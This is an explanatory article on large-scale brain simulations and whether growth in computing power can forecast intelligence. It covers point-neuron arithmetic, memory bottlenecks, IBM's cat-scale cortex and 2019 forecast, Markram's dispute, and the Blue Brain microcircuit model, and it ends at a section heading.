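# Large brain simulations and the forecasting of intelligence from scale

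## How computing power is turned into a forecast of intelligence

A large brain simulation is a computer program that calculates the activity of millions or billions of model neurons, usually on a supercomputer. Several teams have built such programs since 2005. Some of their leaders expected to simulate a working human brain within about ten years, while others forecast only when a computer could run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. Both forecasts rely on the growth of computing power, which has been fast and fairly regular for decades.

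Computers can now run brain models with as many neurons as a human brain. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, September 2026) ran one with 86 billion neurons on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Its neurons fired in patterns like those of a brain at rest, but it did nothing that anyone would call thinking. Language models are networks that developers train to predict text. They copy almost nothing of the brain's anatomy, yet they gained abilities as they grew. Extra computing power has therefore made language models more capable, while so far it has mostly made brain simulations larger. The reasons for this difference start with what a simulated neuron is and what the computer spends its time on.

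### Neurons, synapses and firing

A neuron is a cell that receives electrical signals on branches called dendrites and sends spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses, down a fibre called an axon. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another neuron. Its strength, the synaptic weight, determines how strongly an arriving spike pushes the receiving neuron towards or away from firing. Weights change with experience, a process that neuroscientists call plasticity and presume is the basis of learning.

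The usual count for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, but this figure is less certain than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four male brains and calculated that so small a sample only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same technique on five female brains and counted 61 to 73 billion, a difference nobody has explained.

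Synapses are even harder to count. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵). The most precise estimate it cites is 164 trillion, give or take 17%, for the neocortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) alone, so the bottom of the range is probably too low. In recordings from patients, neurons in the cortex and hippocampus typically fire 0.5 to 4 spikes per second (hertz, Hz) at rest, and some cortical neurons average 10 to 20 Hz or more during a task.

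### A point neuron, one spike at a time

Most very large models use point neurons, which reduce the whole cell to a single voltage. The commonest kind is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ dV/dt = (E − V) + R·I

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, E is the resting voltage that V leaks back towards, I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance. The constant τ sets how quickly V leaks back. The model's only other rule is that when V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the program returns V to a reset value.

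Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts (mV), fires at −50 mV and has a τ of 20 milliseconds, and a steady current makes R·I equal to 25 mV. The program advances in steps of one millisecond, adding (E − V + R·I)/20 to the voltage at each step. The first step adds 25/20, or 1.25 mV, which brings V to −68.75 mV. The second adds slightly less, 1.19 mV, because the leak now pulls V back toward −70 mV. V is near −60 mV after 10 steps and near −54 mV after 20, and it crosses −50 mV on the 32nd. The program then records a spike, resets V to −70 mV, and sends the spike to the neuron's targets, usually a few thousand. The spike reaches each target after a delay, and its effect is proportional to the synapse's weight. If the current were 40% weaker, V would level off at −55 mV and the neuron would never fire.

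Each update takes only a few additions and multiplications. Zanichelli and colleagues put the practical cost at 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond.

A point neuron has no shape. In a real neuron, a branch can produce a local spike, so two inputs that arrive together on one branch may have an effect that the same inputs on separate branches would not. To allow for this, the modeller of a multi-compartment neuron divides the cell into pieces, gives each piece its own voltage and ion channels (the pores that let charge in and out), and couples neighbouring pieces by the current that flows between them. The standard equations for the channels, which Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952, take from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond for a single compartment. A neuron with five compartments therefore requires roughly a hundred times as many operations as a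 point neuron, and highly detailed models have hundreds of compartments. It is not yet known whether a brain model needs two compartments per neuron, five, or hundreds, and only experiment can settle the question.

### Why memory gives out before arithmetic

Every spike has to reach every synapse on the neuron's axon, so the number of synaptic events per second is the number of synapses times the average firing rate. A whole brain with 10¹⁴ synapses produces 10¹⁴ events per second at 1 Hz and 10¹⁵ at 10 Hz. With 10¹⁵ synapses, both figures are ten times higher, so the estimates range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ events per second.

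Assuming one addition per event, even the busiest of these cases would use less than 1% of the capacity of El Capitan, an American supercomputer that can perform 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. This includes the 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second needed to update 86 billion point neurons.

A simulation must also store a target, a weight and a delay for each synapse. If these can be squeezed into 8 bytes, the full set of synapses takes up 0.8 to 8 petabytes. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. The program must also fetch a synapse's 8 bytes each time a spike reaches it, from an address that depends on which neuron fired. Each LineShine node can do about 120 trillion operations per second, while its fast memory delivers about 8 trillion bytes per second. In the time it takes to fetch one synapse, the processors could do about 120 operations, but the synapse requires only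 one or two.

The measured result agrees with this rough calculation. Feng and colleagues sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the 18,432 nodes they used, and they describe spike delivery as "primarily memory-bound". Communication between nodes was also difficult. Messages averaged 357 bytes, but the links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, and each process had to send its spikes to about 19,000 others. Much of their engineering went into bundling messages and doing other work while waiting for them.

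To avoid storing the synapses, the program regenerates them from a random seed each time a neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the model, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. But the method works only if the synapses never change. That matters for any forecast of intelligence, because a network that learned would have to store what it had learned, which would again take petabytes.

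Language models suit the hardware much better. They mostly multiply large, dense tables of numbers, and the chip can use each number it fetches many times. A rise in peak operations per second therefore helps them more directly than it helps a network of sparse, scattered spikes.

A simulation's speed is measured by its real-time factor, which *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices* (2023) defines as computing time divided by simulated time. A factor of 10 means ten seconds of computing for one second of brain activity. In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), a model of a small patch of cortex ran at a factor of exactly 1 on SpiNNaker, a machine designed for spiking networks, though a processor that fell behind under extreme load discarded spikes to keep up. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation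 of a neuronal network of natural density*, got below 1 for the same kind of circuit on a single conventional compute node. They wanted the speed because learning and development take hours and days of biological time. Human-sized models are much slower. One from Fudan University ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often its neurons fired, so simulating the first year of a child's life would take at least 65 years.

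### Simulation and emulation

Project names and everyday usage apply the term "brain simulation" to all the work described so far. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs given the same inputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary omits, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

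Their minimum for an emulation includes a complete, verified connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which), varied cell types, neurons with compartments, full plasticity, and the chemical signals that adjust how groups of neurons respond. The 2026 model had point neurons, fixed weights, and connection probabilities that its makers inferred from brain scans. It met the requirement for the number of neurons but very few of the others.

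Even specialists disagree about what counts as a brain simulation. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, denies that language models are brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's, much as an aeroplane flies without feathers. Under the stricter definition, a simulation is judged only by its outputs, whatever its architecture. The term matters less than what is being forecast. Anyone who forecasts an emulation is also forecasting that somebody will measure a brain in enormous detail, whereas someone who forecasts useful outputs can ignore anatomy.

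### Three links from hardware to general ability

A forecast of intelligence from computing power holds only if hardware determines how large a model can run, the model's size determines whether it behaves faithfully or usefully, and that behaviour amounts to general ability.

The link from hardware to model size is the easiest to quantify. If a model needs N times the capacity of today's machines, and capacity grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is log N / log g years. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic has improved about 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. With the number of chips held fixed, the step from mouse to human then takes 13 years if arithmetic is the limit, 30 if memory bandwidth is, and 42 if the connections between chips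 are. Buying more chips shortens the wait, which is how human-sized runs came so early. Still, extrapolating operations per second may mislead a forecaster, because memory bandwidth or the connections between chips may be the limit.

The same formula shows which uncertainties matter. At the growth rate for arithmetic, the disagreement over neuron numbers shifts the forecast by less than a year, and the tenfold range for synapses shifts it by about four. Moving from point neurons to neurons with five compartments takes a hundred times more computation, which adds eight years. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail, and this range shifts the forecast by 63 years.

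Size is a much weaker guide to behaviour. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human figure. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps to control movement. Where neurons are and how they connect evidently matters a great deal. Small animals are a harder case for the forecasters, because computing power isn't what limits models of them. As Schons points out, a single chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the worm *C. elegans* has about 300, yet nobody has produced a really good model of the worm. Modellers lack the data to set each neuron's parameters.

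Those parameters, especially the synaptic weights, account for much of the contrast between the 2026 run and a language model. The two obvious ways to get good weights are to measure them in a real brain or to learn them by training the network. Feng and colleagues could do neither. Their program drew its weights from a bell curve and kept them fixed, and they explain that the biological evidence is still too thin to support a model of plasticity across the whole brain. All that computing power went into running the network, whereas language model developers use theirs to search for good weights. Training adjusts each parameter in whatever direction reduces the error in predicting text, and the error falls with added computing power along a curve regular enough to extrapolate (a scaling law). Brain modellers have no comparable curve. Even the hardware estimates of Zanichelli and colleagues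 cover only the running of a model and leave out the computation needed to fit it to data, for which they found no reliable general figures.

The step from behaviour to general ability is the least secure. For language models, a lower average error in predicting text does not show which tasks a model can do. Brain models reproduce so little behaviour that the question of general ability barely arises. One model of the fruit fly's brain reproduced the feeding response to sugar while most of its neurons stayed silent, but a real fly also courts, learns and avoids being swatted. The field also has no agreed test of success, so a forecast of "a working human brain" by a certain year leaves unclear what would count as one. Some researchers want to score a model on how well it predicts recorded neural activity, others on whether a virtual animal behaves like the real one, and a model could do well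 on either score and badly on the other.

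## IBM's cat-scale cortex and its forecast for 2019

In October 2005, Eugene Izhikevich, a mathematician and neuroscientist at The Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, simulated the first model with as many neurons as a human brain. It had 100 billion neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses, and represented a sheet of cortex 30 centimetres square together with the thalamus, a relay centre through which most of the senses reach the cortex. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 ordinary processors. According to Izhikevich's account, reproduced in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the model produced alpha and gamma rhythms (two common kinds of brain wave) and clusters of neurons that moved between active and silent states.

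The campus news site TCU 360, reporting on a lecture by Izhikevich at Texas Christian University, put the data at more than 10,000 terabytes, or about ten bytes per synapse. A cluster of 27 processors could not store that much, so the program generated the connections as it needed them, as the LineShine run would do two decades later. Borfitz (2021), in *Desktop PCs Supercharged to Rival Pricey Supercomputers*, credits Izhikevich with pioneering the method, which few people used at the time because computers were too slow. The method again meant giving up learning. The institute had a smaller model with the same anatomy and with plasticity, but the human-sized version left plasticity out, according to a description that Gruber (2013) preserves. The institute presented the run as a benchmark of the resources such models need.

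Izhikevich also forecast that a model of this size might run in real time by 2016 on just under a million processors. Simulating one second had taken 27 processors fifty days, or 4.3 million seconds, so running in real time would have required about 117 million of them. For a million to be enough, each would have to become about 117 times faster in eleven years. That means doubling in speed every 19 months, which was roughly the chip industry's historical pace.

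The blogger who reproduced Izhikevich's account granted that the run sounded like a great achievement, but had always cared more about the smallest and simplest brain that shows intelligence. The blogger wanted to know how many neurons it would need, which parts were essential, and how quickly someone could train it to do something useful, and building a bigger model doesn't answer those questions.

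### From part of a mouse to a cat

Between 2006 and 2009, a team led by Dharmendra Modha, a computer scientist at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California, ran increasingly large models of the cortex on Blue Gene supercomputers. These machines could store the models' synapses, so the synapses could change. The team's program, C2, used point neurons, of which four-fifths were excitatory (pushing their targets towards firing) and one-fifth inhibitory.

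C2 updated every neuron at every time step, but it updated a synapse only when a spike arrived from the sending neuron or when the receiving neuron fired. It had to update synapses when the receiving neuron fired because of its learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Under this rule, a synapse grows stronger if its spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires and weaker if it arrives shortly after.

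Modha (2007), in *FAQs and Summary*, calculated the computing requirements for a model the size of a rat's cortex. If neurons fire once a second on average, the program must make 55 billion neuron updates and 896 billion synapse updates per second. Synapses also account for most of the memory use and message traffic. To run in near real time on the machine available, the program could use at most 16 bytes of storage per synapse, 175 operations per synapse per second, and 66 bytes per message.

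Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, lists the whole series:

| Model | Date | Neurons | Synapses | Processors | Memory | Slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of a mouse cortex | December 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 4,096 | 1 TB | 10 times |
| Rat cortex | April 2007 | 56 million | 448 billion | 32,768 | 8 TB | 10 times |
| 1% of a human cortex | March 2009 | 200 million | 2 trillion | 32,768 | 32 TB | 100 to 1,000 times |
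| Cat cortex | November 2009 (announced) | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | 147,456 | 144 TB | 100 to 1,000 times |

Dividing memory by the number of synapses gives 16 to 20 bytes per synapse in every row. Someone with no knowledge of neuroscience could have predicted the size of the next model quite closely from the memory of the next Blue Gene. Memory was already tight in the first run. Modha (2007) explained in *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* that one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex has about 8,000 synapses per neuron, while the machine had room for 6,300.

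The rat model took nine seconds per simulated second for each hertz of average firing rate, according to Modha (2007), in *Supercomputing 2007*, so at 5 Hz it would have taken 45 seconds. The later models were much slower, even on better machines, because the third model had more than four times as many synapses as the second on the same number of processors, and the team had also cut the time step from 1 millisecond to 0.1, which requires ten times as many neuron updates.

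### What the cat-scale model did

*The cat is out of the bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes the two simulations represented by the last row of the table. Both ran on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and each used essentially all of its memory. One had 1.6 billion neurons with about 5,500 synapses each, wired according to measured anatomy. The other had 900 million neurons with 10,000 synapses each and probabilistic wiring. Both simulations had more synapses than a cat's cortex, which has a little under a billion neurons and just over six trillion synapses.

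The model was based on anatomists' measurements of how strongly the cell types and layers of a cat's cortex connect to one another on average, rather than on a connectome. The simulated cortex also lacked separate regions for functions such as vision and movement. In 2009 Modha's team was still working on those regions and on the long-range fibres between them. It had developed a second program, BlueMatter, to estimate the routes of such fibres in living people from brain scans.

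In one demonstration, the team fed the model an image of the IBM logo. Activity spread from the thalamus into the cortex and across its layers in a pattern that Modha described as remarkably similar to recordings from real brains. In other runs, the whole network alternated between active and quiet periods, as a brain does in sleep or quiet waking. Experimenters could follow every neuron in the model, which no recording from an animal allows.

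These results are real, but the test was modest. Izhikevich's model had also alternated between active and silent states, though its synapses had never learned anything. If a network can produce such rhythms whatever its synaptic weights encode, they are little evidence that it could do anything with what it sees. The IBM team made clear that the model did not learn the logo. Modha had said that the 2007 model did not sniff cheese, and the 2009 disclaimer added that "the cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat". Modha explained that neuroscientists did not yet have a recipe for wiring up a system that thinks. The hope was that a large simulation with many of the right ingredients would help researchers find one.

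### The arithmetic behind 2019

The forecast began from a cat-scale run that was somewhat faster than the table suggests. It amounted to 4.5% of a human cortex, ran 83 times slower than real time, and used a machine with 0.5 petaFLOP/s (0.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) and 144 terabytes of memory. If memory grows in proportion to the model, and computing in proportion to both the model and its speed, a whole human cortex in real time needs:

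memory: 144 TB / 0.045 = 3,200 TB, or 3.2 petabytes

computing: 0.5 petaFLOP/s × 83 / 0.045 ≈ 920 petaFLOP/s, or 0.92 exaFLOP/s

The factor of 83 does not apply to memory, because a slow run stores as many synapses as a fast one. Modha rounded the estimates up to 4 petabytes of memory and a little over 1 exaFLOP/s. The 4.5% corresponds to a human cortex with 200 trillion synapses, not far from the 164 trillion that Zanichelli and colleagues cite.

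The 2019 date came from the twice-yearly list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Vu (2009) noted in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* that an exaFLOP/s was about a thousand times the speed of the fastest machine in 2009. The top machine's speed had nearly doubled each year since the early 1990s, and a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which gives 2019. Modha cautiously forecast that a near real-time simulation at human scale "may become possible" on an exaFLOP/s machine.

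In 2007 Modha had made the same extrapolation from the rat model. He took the human cortex to have 22 billion neurons, 400 times as many as the model, so he multiplied the machine's capacity by 400 and got 3.2 petabytes and 36.8 petaFLOP/s. The memory figure is the same as in 2009, but the computing figure is 25 times smaller. Most of that gap comes from speed, since in 2007 Modha treated a run nine times slower than real time as near enough. Correcting for this raises the 2007 figure to about 330 petaFLOP/s, and the finer time step and more detailed synapses of the later model can account for the rest. At one doubling a year, a 25-fold increase takes between four and five years, so the choice of what to call "real time" and a moderate increase in detail together moved the date by almost half the length of the forecast.

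In 2019 the fastest computer, Summit, reached about 0.15 exaFLOP/s on the standard benchmark. Frontier passed 1 exaFLOP/s in 2022. The memory target was met sooner, with the Japanese machine Fugaku having more than 4 petabytes by 2020. The forecast was good, since it predicted ten years and the hardware took thirteen, and the charts of supercomputer performance clearly deserved some trust.

Teams did later run human-scale simulations, but more slowly than IBM expected. The Fudan model, which came before the LineShine run of Feng and colleagues, was at least 65 times slower than real time. One reason is that IBM's exaFLOP/s figure described the size of a machine, not the amount of arithmetic the neurons needed. Dawn could fetch about one byte from memory per operation, while a LineShine node fetches about one byte per fifteen operations. An exaFLOP/s of modern hardware therefore delivers spikes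 far more slowly than two thousand Dawns would have.

Computing requirements do not always grow in proportion to the model, either. R&D World reported on work from 2018 by Markus Diesmann and colleagues, whose simulator kept one bit on every processor for every neuron in the network. With a billion neurons, these bits already took up a large part of each node's memory. At human scale, each processor would have needed 100 times more memory than the supercomputers of the day provided, and the next generation was unlikely to supply it. Adding processors of the same kind would not have helped, because each would have needed its own copy of these bits, so the software had to change.

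### Markram's letter

The cat-scale paper won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing, in its special category. Within days Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and copied reporters. In the letter, which jbenet (2012) reproduces in full, he called the announcement a scam, a hoax and a "mass deception of the public". Markram argued that point neurons leave out 99.999% of the brain because they have no branches or detailed ion channels, and that the result was not even close to an ant's brain in complexity. He also said that simulations of this sort had been around for decades, that his own group had run tens of millions of such points as a benchmark, and that any good simulator could handle a billion on a big enough computer.

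Markram was not a neutral judge. He led Blue Brain, a rival project that simulated neurons in far more detail, and earlier that year he had promised a simulated human brain within ten years. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung writes that Markram and IBM began as partners in 2005 and that the relationship soured when Modha started a competing project inside the company.

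Markram's letter was right about how simple the neurons were, but IBM had never claimed otherwise. His claim that the computing was trivial is weaker. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) quoted Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, who doubted that other simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes and was impressed that C2 balanced the workload to within 0.3%. Chandler's group worked for two of IBM's competitors, so he had no obvious reason to flatter IBM.

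Some of IBM's statements about the simulation were more misleading than others. Modha corrected journalists who wrote "cat brain" instead of "cat-scale". Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) repeats a remark he made before the announcement, that the model was "really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function". But the announcement also referred to approaching "mammalian-scale intelligence", and Vu, writing for IBM's partner laboratory, called a run at a small fraction of normal speed "near real-time". eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* said that IBM had simulated a brain similar to a cat's, a mistake that a careful reader could have avoided, though the publicity did not make that easy.

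Seung thought the letter did more damage than Markram intended, because neither his project nor Modha's had a well-defined criterion of success. Anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say that they resemble a brain, Seung argued, and Markram had no better proof than Modha. Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, made a similar criticism in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. He wrote that the large simulations from both camps looked much more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than anything a cat does. Neither had senses or a way to move, and both lacked structures such as the cerebellum and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Sejnowski expected that a human-sized version in 2019 would resemble at best a baby's brain, "or perhaps a psychotic one". He also suggested that the two men compare their models directly, which might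 show how much function is lost by using simpler neurons.

More detail would not have fixed the problem Sejnowski described, and more computing power would have fixed only part of it. C2 had plasticity, which many larger models have since omitted, but it had nothing to learn from because it had no body, no task, and no measure of success to guide its weights. It also ran too slowly to gain much experience. The machine forecast for 2019 would have solved only the speed problem. IBM gave no date for cognition, and its calculations provided no basis for one.

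### From Compass to TrueNorth

IBM's simulations also helped it design a new kind of chip. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, was funding the work through a programme called SyNAPSE, which aimed to fit a million neurons and 10 billion synapses on each chip and run it on very little power. Modha described the cat-scale run as equivalent to a thousand of these chips, and designers could use C2 to try out features before anyone built them.

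By 2012 the team had a new simulator, Compass, which modelled the planned chip more directly. Its basic unit was a "neurosynaptic core" of 256 neurons with 256 inputs, which gives 65,536 possible connections. In November 2012 the team ran about two billion simulated cores on Sequoia, a Blue Gene/Q at Livermore with 1.5 petabytes of memory. The simulation had 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, and it ran 1,542 times slower than real time.

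The run had six times as many neurons as a human brain, and its number of synapses was at the lower end of the human range. It therefore had far fewer synapses per neuron than a brain. The core's design fixed the number at about 260, compared with more than 5,000 in the cat-scale model. The run tested a chip architecture at a scale that DARPA had chosen with the human brain in mind, and IBM did not present it as a biologically realistic brain.

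The run also gives a rough check on the arithmetic behind the 2019 forecast. Sequoia's peak was about 20 petaFLOP/s, so running the simulation 1,542 times faster, in real time, would take about 31 exaFLOP/s. That is about thirty times the 2009 estimate, which assumed more synapses. The two programs modelled different things, so the ratio is only a loose comparison, but it shows how much an estimate of the computing needed for "human scale" depends on the model used.

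Power was a more pressing problem for IBM. Sequoia used about 8 megawatts, according to Popular Science (2013), so simulating one second consumed around 3.4 megawatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in four months. A brain runs on about 20 watts. The same article described Neurogrid, a special-purpose board that ran a million neurons in real time on 5 watts.

IBM's TrueNorth chip appeared in 2014. It had the promised million neurons and drew about 70 milliwatts, but it had only 256 million synapses, about a fortieth of the original target. The chip did not learn, so engineers trained a network on conventional computers, mostly for tasks such as recognising objects in images, and then loaded the weights onto it.

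Its successor, NorthPole, came out in 2023 and dropped spikes. It runs ordinary artificial neural networks and borrows from the brain mainly by placing memory right beside the circuits that compute, which avoids much of the time and energy spent fetching weights. Modha's website lists a NorthPole system for running large language models among recent work.

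## The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

When Markram called IBM's cat-scale simulation a hoax in November 2009, he had been working on an alternative for four years. His Blue Brain Project started in 2005 at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, with its own Blue Gene supercomputer. Markram believed that a model could behave like a brain only if its parts behaved like real neurons. IBM's team simulated more than a billion point neurons, while Blue Brain spent its first ten years working towards a model of about 31,000 neurons from the cortex of a young rat, each with its own branches and ion channels.

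### Ten years to a human brain

In his talk *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2009, Markram said that his group had finished a proof of concept on a small part of a rodent's brain and was now scaling it up to a human brain. He concluded that it was not impossible to build a brain, that "we can do it within 10 years", and that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to speak at TED.

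Markram's argument started from the idea that the neocortex consists of small modules called columns. A human has about a million of them, because evolution found a design that worked and kept duplicating it, so anyone who could reconstruct one column would have most of the design. No two brains have the same neurons, but when Markram's team swapped the neurons in its model, moved them or changed their number, the overall pattern of the wiring stayed the same. The model therefore did not have to copy any particular brain. The mathematics already existed, since "only a handful of equations" describe how neurons fire and communicate.

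The remaining requirement was computing power. Markram said that simulating one neuron took about as much as a laptop could provide, so a column needed the equivalent of 10,000 laptops, which IBM could fit into a machine the size of a refrigerator. He had waited years for such a machine. In Boston University's *Mind over matter*, Markram recalls that he first approached IBM too early, and that when he went back "they had a computer with enough processors".

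The numbers in the talk imply a completion date later than 2019. A million columns would need ten billion laptops, a million times as many as one column. At one doubling a year, the rate behind IBM's forecast, a millionfold increase in computing power takes 20 years. Starting from Dawn, the much larger machine that IBM used that autumn, and counting each of its processors as a laptop, reduces the wait to 16 years. To finish in ten years, Markram's team would also have had to reduce the computation needed to simulate each neuron by a factor of about 65.

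Learning was a bigger gap in the plan. Markram compared the neocortex to a grand piano with a million keys, which takes years to master, and mentioned in passing that his team had not trained its column. His ten-year plan covered building the model, but he did not estimate how long training it would take.

### How the team built a piece of rat cortex

The main result came six years later. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of somatosensory cortex, the part of the cortex that processes touch, from two-week-old rats. Nobody had measured most of what such a model needs, so the team measured samples of what it could and used rules to infer the rest.

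To model the shapes of the neurons, the researchers first recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of living tissue and stained them. Experts could sort 2,052 of these by shape, and the team traced 1,009 in three dimensions. Combining these results with published work, the team identified 55 types. Slicing the tissue had cut off some branches, so a program restored the missing ends. It then made extra copies of each neuron with slightly different branch angles and lengths, so that the model would not repeat the same few shapes.

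The team next decided how many neurons to put in the block and where to put them. Published densities ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. These were too low to account for the number of synapses, so the team made its own count and found about 109,000. The block was as tall as the cortex is thick, about 2.1 millimetres, and just wide enough for the dendrites at its centre to be nearly as dense as in a larger piece of tissue. It held about 31,000 neurons, 87% of them excitatory. A program chose random positions within each layer and assigned each one a traced neuron whose branches reached the appropriate layers.

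Once the neurons were in place, the program searched for points where an axon came close enough to another neuron's dendrite to form a synapse, and found about 638 million. Real neurons use only a small fraction of these points, so the program removed most of them in stages. First it deleted some at random. Then it deleted the links between neurons that touched at too few points, because connected neurons in the cortex usually share several synapses. Finally it removed more connections until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched measurements. About 37 million synapses remained, about 6% of the original points, forming about 8 million connections between pairs of neurons.

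To make the model neurons fire, the team spread up to 13 kinds of ion channel over the neurons' branches. It did not know the density of each kind, so a search algorithm adjusted the densities until the model neuron's spikes resembled recorded ones in features such as height, width and frequency. The team then tested each neuron with currents not used in the fitting and kept the roughly 40% that responded realistically. Combining shapes with firing patterns gave 207 kinds of neuron. The axons were much simpler. The program simulated only the first stretch of each one and then delivered the spike after a delay that depended on distance, much as a program for point neurons does.

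Most synapses in such a block belong to axons that enter from elsewhere. The team used the space left on the dendrites to estimate that there were 147 million of these synapses, for a total of 184 million. This total closely matched the 182 million found in a parallel electron microscope study, which served as a check on the anatomy.

### What the model reproduced

The most convincing test of the model's behaviour involved calcium, which affects how readily synapses release their chemical signals. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice as much calcium as surrounds neurons in a living animal. With that much calcium, the simulated neurons fired together in slow bursts, about one per second. When the calcium was lowered to the natural level, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. The team then lowered the calcium around real slices and recorded the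 same change. They had not fitted the model to this result.

Markram and colleagues also tried to replicate several recent animal experiments without adjusting the model to match them, an approach they called "zero tweak". To imitate the touch of a single whisker, they sent one pulse down 60 simulated fibres from the thalamus. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory neurons generally responded first, as they do in anaesthetised rats. Fewer neurons reduced their firing in the model than in the animals. Other runs showed two patterns that other laboratories had found in living cortex. Groups of three neurons fired in precisely repeated sequences, and some neurons closely followed the activity of the whole population while others fired independently of it.

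These matches are good evidence that the reconstruction captured real features of the circuit, because the team did not tune millions of synapses to obtain them. But the team did choose the calcium level and the background current that kept neurons close to firing, and it ran all these tests near the point where bursts give way to irregular activity. That choice affected the results, since the repeated sequences disappeared when the researchers lowered the calcium further.

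The tests also do not show how much of the detail was necessary. In the model, matching inhibitory input largely cancelled fluctuations in excitatory input, but theorists had already obtained this effect from much simpler networks. Comparing simple and detailed models directly, as Sejnowski suggested, would have been a better way to find out what the extra detail contributed.

The model performed no task. In the experiment that came closest to one, the team stimulated two nearby places and tested whether individual neurons responded differently. Many did when the places were 150 micrometres apart, and a few did at 50. The researchers made this comparison themselves by analysing the spikes afterwards. The simulated tissue did not use the difference to move a body or make a decision.

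The team also built versions of the circuit with 10 to 1,000 minicolumns, narrow vertical groups of about 100 neurons. The circuit's behaviour changed as it grew to about 300 minicolumns, the size of the original block, and then levelled off. The largest version had more than three times as many neurons as the original but showed no new kind of activity. Markram and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found the smallest functional unit of the cortex. The result is also a reason to doubt that adding more columns would by itself produce intelligence. The model lacked the long-range connections and experience that make columns in a real brain differ from one another.

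### Synaptic strengths that nobody had measured

The reconstruction was weakest in its synaptic weights, the part that matters most for forecasting intelligence. The team needed a conductance for each kind of connection in the model, which determines how much current a synapse passes when a spike arrives. It had usable published values for only nine of the 1,941 kinds.

Even those nine values made the simulated responses too weak. The team concluded that the original experiments had underestimated excitatory conductances about threefold and inhibitory ones about twofold, and raised the values until the responses matched recordings. Some other studies supported this correction. The team then averaged the corrected values within broad classes, such as excitatory neurons connecting to inhibitory ones, and used the averages for all the other connections. It checked the results against ten further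 kinds of connection and found a correlation of 0.6 with measured responses. The program drew the strength of each synapse at random from a bell curve around the average.

This procedure gives a plausible piece of rat cortex, but it cannot recover anything a particular rat has learned. Two rats could have the same average synaptic strengths even if only one had learned its way through a maze. Measuring the average strength of 1,000 synapses gives one equation with 1,000 unknowns. A faster computer can find more solutions, but it cannot identify which one matches the rat, because the measurement does not contain that information.

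The 2015 model could not learn useful synaptic strengths because it left out lasting plasticity. It also lacked neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond), glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells) and direct electrical junctions between neurons.

Computation can sometimes supply a missing value when several measurements constrain it. The team discovered in this way that the published cell densities were too low, and a new count confirmed it. Markram's 2009 argument depended on this kind of inference. If every rat shares the same basic wiring, a modeller can combine data from many rats and fill the gaps with rules. But the result is an average, untrained cortex, and his own comparison with the piano implies that such a cortex would still need to learn skills.

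Even more data is missing for models of the human cortex. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) describes a network of 3.5 million neurons and 43 billion synapses that represents every area of one hemisphere with a small patch. The model uses patterns from other species to determine which layers the connections between areas start and end in. Its activity resembled recordings from resting people after those connections were strengthened.

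### The Human Brain Project

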